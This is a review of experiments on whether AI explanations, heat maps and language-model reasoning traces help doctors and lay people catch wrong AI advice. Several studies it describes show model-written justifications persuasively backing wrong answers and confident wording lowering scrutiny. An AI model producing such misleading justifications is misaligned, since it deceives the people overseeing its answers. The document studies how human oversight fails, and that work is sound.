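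A researcher was also listening, and often asking questions. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, lists questions for participants who fall silent. One asks why they checked the evidence, the explanation or the AI's certainty. Participants who hear that question early have a good reason to check next time. The doctors in specialist training were told to describe their thinking as if trainees were shadowing them, which invited them to justify each step.

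The ten programmers who thought aloud in Kaufman and Murali's study judged 78% of the assertions correctly. Participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same five programs with the same mix of correct and incorrect assertions. The groups contained different people, and only the think-aloud group always had accurate comments, but talking to a researcher probably accounts for some of the gap. However, Chen and colleagues' participants accepted most of the wrong income predictions that came with feature-based explanations, even while telling a researcher their reasons.

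People may also leave things out or misjudge what influenced them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, one participant said only when asked that they had not seen the explanations. Many of the doctors in specialist training agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected their decision, and the researchers accepted this. Some of the doctors were probably wrong, since people are often unaware of what influences them.

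## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Since people often misjudge what influenced them, many researchers study only people's decisions. They give some participants the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, and they make sure some of the advice is wrong. If explanations expose the AI's mistakes, participants who see an explanation should accept less of the wrong advice and at least as much of the right advice.

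In early studies, explanations made people more accurate at tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the experiments they tabulated, the AI alone did better than people who had its help. On the fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. Participants could therefore have become more accurate by following the AI more often, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

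Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases where the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

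On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over the confidence figure. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a pilot with beer reviews, this effect was weaker when the highlighting also marked words that counted against the AI's answer. With one-sided highlighting, a reader could stop at a positive first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. The researchers then showed the opposing case only when the AI was unsure, but that did not significantly improve accuracy either.

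### Heat maps from a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can spot a bad model this way. The study asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased model.

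The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For this model, the maps coloured the bones, whose density indicates age, rather than the lungs. A clinician who understood the map could see that the model's diagnosis had no good basis.

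Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. Heat maps therefore reduced the biased model's harm by about two points, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps clearly did not reverse the whole 11.3-point drop, though they could have reversed more than half of it.

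The chocolate inspectors rejected the AI's verdict when its box marked an intact bar, but fewer clinicians than might be expected rejected a pneumonia diagnosis based on bones. Jabbour's explanation, in the university's article, is that clinicians have to understand what the heat map means. Anyone can see when a box marks a fault that isn't there, but a heat map represents the model's calculations, and a clinician who sees colour in an odd place may dismiss the map as crude and keep the diagnosis.

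Heat maps may also add little when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

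### Boxes, typical images and text on chest X-rays

An experiment with 220 American physicians compared two kinds of explanation for a suggested diagnosis. Some physicians saw labelled boxes around the relevant areas of the chest X-ray. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. All looked at the patient's X-ray before the advice appeared, and the advice was right for six of their eight cases.

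| | Boxes | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

With either explanation, physicians misdiagnosed about three quarters of the cases with wrong advice. They may have made some of these errors on their own, but it is unclear how many because nobody diagnosed the cases without AI. If all the errors came from following the AI, discrimination was about 16 points with boxes and 11 with typical images. If some physicians rejected the advice and then made a different mistake, it was higher. The advantage of boxes over typical images on right advice was statistically significant, but their small disadvantage on wrong advice was not.

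The physicians spent hardly any more time on wrong advice than on right advice, whereas the doctors in the eye-tracking experiments had looked more when advice was wrong. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, even when the AI was wrong, which the researchers interpreted as reliance without verification. That interpretation is uncertain because a physician can check a box at a glance, which would look the same as not checking. The physicians' confidence and ratings of usefulness did not differ detectably between the two explanations, so they were probably unaware that the boxes sped up their agreement.

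Neither group read a written justification. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heat maps in *Fool Me Once?*. Their 85 participants, doctors and medical students who were not specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw the AI's finding alone for a quarter of the X-rays, with a heat map for another quarter, with a short text in the style of a radiology report for another, and with both the text and the map for the rest.

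Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only a text explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, they were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less often than with both. Yet they ranked the AI with text highest of the four and the AI with heat maps lowest. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same model made all the predictions.

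Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was mostly correct, participants were about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still accompany a wrong diagnosis, because the same shadow can fit several diseases. Someone who checked every statement in such an explanation against the image would find little wrong with it.

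When right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one, text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. This suggests that readers can use a poor explanation as a warning. But a hospital can't ensure that its AI's explanations are poor whenever the advice is wrong, and over all cases the four conditions did not differ significantly.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

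The most favourable medical result for long explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, an older language model. The first was a short answer of about 63 words with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each. The third explained a single diagnosis step by step in about 189 words.

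Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model do not support that conclusion well:

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
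|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the model got right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Right diagnosis followed, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

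Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer. Discrimination was 60 to 64 points with the step-by-step explanation and 51 to 65 with the short answer. These are ranges because the overall rates depend on how many explanations were flawed. The step-by-step group followed more right diagnoses, but only where the explanation was flawed. That improved their accuracy, but it would be odd if they were testing the reasoning.

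Part of the gain also came from the model, which got one more case in 20 right when it explained its steps. That could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations. But in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step group's accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 89.6% for the short-answer group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

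The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63% of the time, even though the list gave four alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete and so keeps doctors from thinking of others. The list also had more wrong top diagnoses than the other formats, and the mistakes in those additional cases may have been hard to spot. In all three groups, the radiologists were less accurate than the language model alone, the same pattern that Bansal and colleagues had criticised in earlier research.

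### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

A reader's knowledge should affect how well they can judge an explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or text written by a language model.

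There were only two possible answers, so the changes in acceptance follow directly from the reported changes in accuracy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people gave the AI's answer with its help than without it.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | +14.6 | −6.0 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | +15.3 | −5.8 |
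| With similar images | +10.9 | +17.0 | −6.1 |
| With text | +13.4 | +21.1 | −7.7 |

Discrimination fell with every kind of help, partly because people already gave most of the right answers on their own, so wrong advice had more room than right advice to change their answers. Text had the largest effect in both columns. It also produced the best overall accuracy, 7.7 points above people's unaided performance, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, text raised acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points and of wrong advice by 6.5. With the same effects, text would lead to lower accuracy than the bare prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

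The language model wrote its texts to support whatever the image classifier had predicted. When the classifier called one harmless mole a melanoma, the text stated that one half did not match the other, a recognised warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely described features that were absent but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay person has little chance of catching. When the AI was right, people followed low-quality texts more than low-quality heat maps or similar images, so they were probably responding to something other than the quality of the argument.

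The harder task for the 153 primary care doctors was to name the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and their accuracy was 21.5 percentage points higher with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's errors. Xu explains in Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

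That account is plausible and fits how the intensive care doctors behaved, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. When doctors are right only 11.5% of the time, wrong advice can't lower their accuracy much. If a doctor replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one, accuracy stays the same even though the doctor has deferred completely. To show that doctors resisted wrong advice, the researchers would need to report how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answer.

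Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and this group was larger among the students than among the doctors. But the definition also includes people who reject the AI's wrong answers but make different mistakes, which less knowledgeable people do more often.

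Text explanations helped the doctors least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so Zewe's statement that clinicians did best without an explanation is stronger than the data support. Text did help the doctors judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI.

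The doctors' apparent resistance may also depend on their answering before they see the AI's advice. The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice and text came before the doctor's own answer. Each of the eight conditions had only about 19 doctors, so this difference amounts to three or four people.

### Where explanations improved discrimination

Explanations sometimes help people accept more right advice and less wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clear example with LSAT questions, one of the tasks on which Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit. Judging from the reported percentages, the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

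| | Agreed when AI was right | Answered correctly when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the language model's explanations did better on both kinds of question, and their accuracy of 72.5% exceeded the AI's 60%. Agreeing with the AI more often could not have produced these results. They accepted at most 52.5% of the AI's wrong answers, so their discrimination was at least 37 points. The exact figure isn't available because someone who rejects a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can still choose another wrong one. Judging from the statistics, each group had only about 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

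The used-car experiment gives a more typical result. Mishra and colleagues also ran versions that separate the effect of the written explanations from that of the more detailed verdicts. The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and had no measurable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, which implies that acceptance of wrong advice rose by roughly two points, so any improvement in telling the two apart was very small.

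Results in medicine are similarly mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This count weights small and large studies equally, and people can perform better without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Still, the mixed results suggest that it is more useful to ask what an explanation must do to work than whether explanations work in general.

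One condition follows from the definition of discrimination. Suppose that a reader accepts advice only when its explanation seems sound. Then

discrimination = P(seems sound | advice right) − P(seems sound | advice wrong)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. If a language model can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, the two probabilities are equal and the explanation is useless for catching errors, however carefully people read it. The dermatology texts came close to this for lay readers.

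The explanations that helped people tell right advice from wrong seem to have met the condition in similar ways. The LSAT questions contained everything needed to test an argument, and following an argument is easier than finding one. The chocolate inspectors could quickly see whether a box contained a fracture. In the income task, people with example-based explanations could see whether the AI had been wrong about two similar cases. Checking therefore took little effort and didn't require an expert. What people checked also tended to look worse when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues' participants did not benefit on the LSAT despite these advantages, perhaps because the explanations were less clear or because a confidence figure already served as a warning.

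Kayser and colleagues' combination of text and heat map may have worked for a related reason. If the text mentions the lower left lung but the map highlights the upper right, a reader can notice the contradiction without knowing the diagnosis.

### Skipping the explanation or being persuaded by it

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis that came with an explanation may have skipped the explanation, or may have read it and found it convincing. The recorded decision doesn't show which happened, but the remedies differ. A doctor who skipped the explanation needs a shorter one or a reason to read it. If the explanation was persuasive, rereading it might make the doctor even more confident, so the doctor needs something that could contradict it, such as the original evidence or the case for another diagnosis.

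Most of the experiments on outcomes can't show whether people skipped the explanation or looked at it and were persuaded. The clinicians who followed the biased model may never have looked at the heat map, or may have looked and seen nothing alarming. Spitzer and colleagues found that the correctness of the explanation had only a limited influence on whether radiologists followed a diagnosis, which could be because the radiologists skipped the explanations or because they read them and missed the flaws.

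In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made it harder to skip the sources cited by a language model. Their 46 participants, nearly all qualified doctors working in dermatology, each answered 16 questions. They then saw the model's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

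The informative cases are those in which exactly one of the two, doctor or model, was right at first:

| | Doctor saw support in a source | Doctor saw no support | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Gave up own right answer when the model was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Judging the sources helped doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. They thought the sources supported 71% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so if they had accepted only the answers they thought were supported, their acceptance rate would have been 23 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The actual difference was 29 points, presumably because they combined the sources with what they already knew.

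But when doctors believed that a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had at least considered the sources enough to rate them, so it's more likely that the sources persuaded them than that they skipped the sources. But a doctor can tick "supports" without reading closely, and one who already finds the answer appealing may be quicker to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that saw answers without sources, so they can't say in how many of the 15 cases the doctor would have switched anyway.

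Skipping probably doesn't fully explain the results of Kayser and colleagues' experiment either. Participants spent 42.8 seconds on each X-ray with a text explanation and 36.0 seconds without an explanation, and after each case they had to say how useful the explanation had been. The texts were short enough to read in the additional seven seconds. People can also skip most of a long text and still be persuaded by it, if they read a few lines and trust the rest, as probably happened in the dropout experiment.

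Researchers could estimate how many people read an explanation closely by planting contradictions in it, since only someone who reads the explanation can notice them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers, and that inconsistencies within an explanation can reduce this reliance. If acceptance of wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points when their explanations contained a contradiction, then in at least 20% of cases someone must have read far enough to find it. The remaining acceptances wouldn't show whether people had read the explanation, since people can read a contradiction without noticing it.

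## What happens when people are shown a language model's reasoning

Reasoning traces can be far longer than the written justifications used in most experiments on explanations. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small open model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens per mathematics question. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is very roughly 10,000 words, or 40 minutes of reading. Models write much less for easy questions, but even short traces ramble. In one trace reproduced in the paper, a model works out that a girl needs another $5 for a wallet, then recalculates the sum, rereads the question and solves the problem again with an equation before it answers.

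What users see depends on the product. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show the full reasoning trace, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Most commercial chatbots show a shortened version, and ChatGPT usually folds it into a drop-down panel that users can ignore. User studies mostly measure how the trace affects the person who sees it, rather than whether it reports what really produced the answer.

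### Arguments for and against an answer

In one experiment, researchers wanted to simulate a situation in which people cannot verify a language model's answer, so they chose participants without the expertise to solve the problems. The problems came from JEEBench, a collection of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged whether the model's answer was right. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that a model wrote afterwards to support the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

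The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether they were right or wrong, and that only the two-sided text helped people tell the difference. Their acceptance rates support this only in part. (The last two columns follow from the first two, given that about half of the answers were wrong.)

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
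|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 44% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 42% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 41% |

The last column appears to show what the researchers call false trust. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about four points. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they improved at telling right answers from wrong ones as much as people who saw the two-sided text.

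The two-sided text did reduce acceptance of wrong answers by seven points, more than any other format, and catching wrong answers is the main purpose of oversight. But the percentages seem to be based on only about 100 judgements each, so the difference between any two figures in the same column has a margin of error of around 14 points. The seven-point reduction could easily be due to chance.

There is still good reason to expect two-sided arguments to help, because a model that has to argue against its own answer will probably find a stronger objection when the answer is wrong, even if it can defend right and wrong answers equally well. The risk is that people will abandon a right answer after reading a clever objection. Among participants who said they knew the solution, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides, though these subgroups must have been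 very small.

Participants called the argument for the answer, the most one-sided text, helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided text, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the full trace. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Their judgements were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% compared with 55.8%), because most of those answers were wrong. An unhelpful trace was therefore a mild warning that the answer was wrong. If a model rewrites its reasoning as a smooth justification, readers may lose that warning.

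### Full traces and summaries on law-school problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten LSAT-style logical reasoning questions each, which they had a reasonable chance of solving themselves. The researchers chose questions on which the AI alone scored five out of ten. Participants had a chatbot beside each question and had to send it at least one message per question, with no upper limit. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw a summary of its reasoning together with the answer. The third group saw the full reasoning trace first and then had to press a button to see the answer.

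| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries of the model's reasoning raised people's trust in the AI but did not improve their performance. The groups were large enough that a rough calculation rules out a gain of more than about a quarter of a question. People shown full traces trusted the AI as much as those shown summaries but answered fewer questions correctly.

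The drop can't be attributed to the length of the trace, because two other things also changed. The other two groups got answers from GPT-5, but its full reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. They chose questions in advance that both models answered equally well, but participants chatted with the models live, and the smaller one may have given worse replies to follow-up questions. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues hid it so that people would think for themselves first, but some may never have pressed the button, and the paper does not report how many did.

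Someone who copied the AI would have scored about five. People shown only answers or summaries beat that by more than one question, but people shown full traces beat it by less than half a question. The full-trace group seem to have contributed less of their own reasoning, which fits their descriptions of what they did. About 35% of them said they used the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Fewer said they formed their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning (20.8% against 28.6%). Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden. One participant called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

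All three groups overestimated their scores. The full-trace group overestimated most, because its members scored lower but guessed about the same as everyone else. Within each group, people's estimates barely correlated with their scores (about 0.1 or less). Seeing the reasoning apparently didn't help them notice which questions they had probably got wrong. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoy the interaction when the trace is fluent, and take that enjoyment as a sign that they are doing well. In their analysis, how stimulating people found the chatbot predicted overestimation better than trust did. But people rated both after they had finished, so feeling successful may equally have made the chatbot seem more enjoyable.

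### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) controlled whether the reasoning was sound, which *Explaining Too Much?* did not. It did this in a separate experiment from the one that recorded gaze during fact verification. Each of the 68 participants asked a chatbot six factual questions that the researchers had chosen. The reasoning was sound for three questions and contained a deliberate error for the other three. It ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt or neither.

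| | Answer accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Ended with confidence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Ended with doubt | 84% |

A flawed rationale could accompany a right answer, so the 86% acceptance rate doesn't necessarily show gross overreliance. In the paper's example, a chatbot is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers no. Its reasoning first places Miami in California, then says that the city lies on the Atlantic and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Anyone who rejected that answer because of the mistake about California was wrong, as were the chocolate inspectors who rejected a correct verdict because its box was in the wrong place. A low acceptance rate here would have shown that people read the reasoning closely, but it would also have meant worse decisions.

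The experiment offers some evidence that people read the reasoning. As with planted contradictions, the fall in acceptance implies a minimum. People read as far as the flaw in at least 8% of cases, and as far as the sentence about confidence, which came at the end, in at least 12%. The true shares may be higher, since someone who noticed the error about California but already knew where Miami is would have accepted the answer anyway.

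The effect of the last sentence is also worrying, because the researchers added it whether or not the reasoning was sound. A model that routinely expresses confidence could therefore lead more people to accept its answers without giving them better reasons.

Some participants saw the reasoning at once, others after a short delay, and others only if they pressed a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so this is weak evidence that the format doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues don't report how often participants pressed the button, so the study doesn't show how many people choose to look at reasoning when it is optional.

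### Finding errors when someone asks for them

People can accept a model's answer whether or not they noticed a flaw in its reasoning, so some researchers ask them directly about flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

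| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about three in five omissions. Some of the detections were probably lucky guesses, since 15.5% of people reported an error where there was none. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, so readers have to know what should be there. They also seem to be common. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, omissions were the most frequent type of error for every model, at roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they profiled. However, leaving out an obvious step can be brevity rather than a failure, and some participants may have seen the omissions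 that way.

Participants did not report a third of the contradictions, even though they had to answer a question about errors. Detection rates are likely to be lower in ordinary use, where people have less reason to look for errors.

Confident wording made people report fewer errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning contained words like "might" and "possibly", 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it contained words like "definitely". Park and colleagues interpret this as reduced scrutiny. However, these figures are too low to be averages for flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include sound reasoning, where every reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors in general, without making them much worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

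People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 and 4.21), while those who found an error agreed less (3.30). Perhaps people who like a verdict don't look hard at the reasons for it, or perhaps finding an error turns them against the verdict. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that agreement reduces attention. The dropout experiment is better evidence for that, because people seem to have read less of an explanation when the AI agreed with them.

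### Six ways to lay out the same reasoning

A clearer layout might help people notice errors in a model's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in all six layouts, then inserted a single error into some of the reasoning. Fifty participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, tried to find the faulty step.

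| Layout | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

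The favourite layout, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Readers may take the plan for a summary of the solution and, if it seems sensible, check the calculation less carefully. Plain steps did best on both measures, and participants also rated them the easiest to understand and the most reliable basis for decisions.

Lim and colleagues emphasize that participants considered the series of smaller problems the best layout for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. That criticism is a little harsh, because people found 90.5% of the faulty steps in this layout. The false-alarm rates are also very uncertain. Each participant checked only one piece of reasoning in each layout, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two people out of 26 and five out of 24. The comparison is less even because the factual problems had errors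 in only two of the six layouts.

In a separate task, participants chose the step they thought led most directly to the answer. They agreed only modestly, scoring between 0.11 and 0.37 depending on the layout, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can't reliably skim the reasoning and check only the important steps if they don't know which steps are important.

Rewriting the reasoning for human readers has had a similar result. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people found rewritten solutions to mathematical word problems more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones, but they did not judge the answers significantly more accurately or become more likely to correct them. The rewritten solutions were considerably longer because the researchers wanted each step to make sense on its own. The extra reading may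 have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

### When people know something the model doesn't

Seeing a model's reasoning can also affect how people use their own knowledge. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. Participants first decided alone, then saw a language model's recommendation and decided again. In the first 20 cases, both the participant and the AI had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the participant also saw a personality rating, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

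One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, and the others saw brief or extensive reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All groups used the personality rating and became much more accurate. But those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often than those who didn't, even though they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. They also gained less from the extra information. Someone who reads a sensible discussion of a candidate's education and experience may forget that it leaves out personality, much as Park and colleagues' participants overlooked missing steps.

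"Crowds out" is a strong description of this effect. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 cases, where following the AI was a good policy. Participants who saw reasoning therefore had less to gain afterward, so the gap of two or three points exaggerates how much knowledge went unused. The increase in agreement with a less informed adviser is a clearer sign of a problem, but it was small, and most participants who had a reason to override the AI presumably did so with or without its reasoning.

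Extensive reasoning had about the same effect as brief reasoning. The extensive version gave three lines of argument and the brief version gave only the first, so people may have made up their minds before reaching the second. Or they may have read little of either version. The researchers displayed the text word by word to ensure that people read it, but at 20 words a second, about five times as fast as most adults read. Seeing that the AI had reasons may have been enough to raise agreement, whatever the reasons were.

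In the loan experiment, people with private knowledge undervalued the AI's explanation. In the hiring experiment, they got the explanation for free and used their private knowledge slightly less. People therefore seem to have difficulty combining the two, and may give too little weight to either.

### How people get through a long trace

Felder and colleagues gave four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualisation, early versions of a tool that divides a language model's reasoning trace into phases and summarises each one. Clicking on a summary opens more detailed summaries, and clicking on those opens the original text. All four experts started with the summaries and opened only the parts that interested them. One described reading the summary and label first to "narrow my search space". Another complained that with the raw trace everything was there and "you had to scroll".

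The tool encouraged this approach, so the experts' behaviour doesn't show what they would do with an ordinary chatbot. The approach is a sensible way to read a long document, but it makes the reader depend on whatever wrote the summaries, in this case a second language model. An expert who reads in a summary that the model "verified" its result may never open the part where the verification went wrong. Experts also can't open a step that is missing from the trace.

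In a later comparison, 18 people from varied backgrounds described a model's strategy more accurately and found the task less tiring with the finished tool than with the raw text. Understanding a strategy is an important part of inspection, but it is different from testing whether the strategy worked.

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let people edit the model's reasoning. Their tool, Hippo, shows the reasoning as a branching diagram while the model writes it, and users can delete a branch, correct it or add their own before the model answers. An early version paused at every branch for the user to confirm it, and people quickly lost patience when the reasoning was long. The researchers changed the tool to pause only when the model needs information about the user, who can decline to answer.

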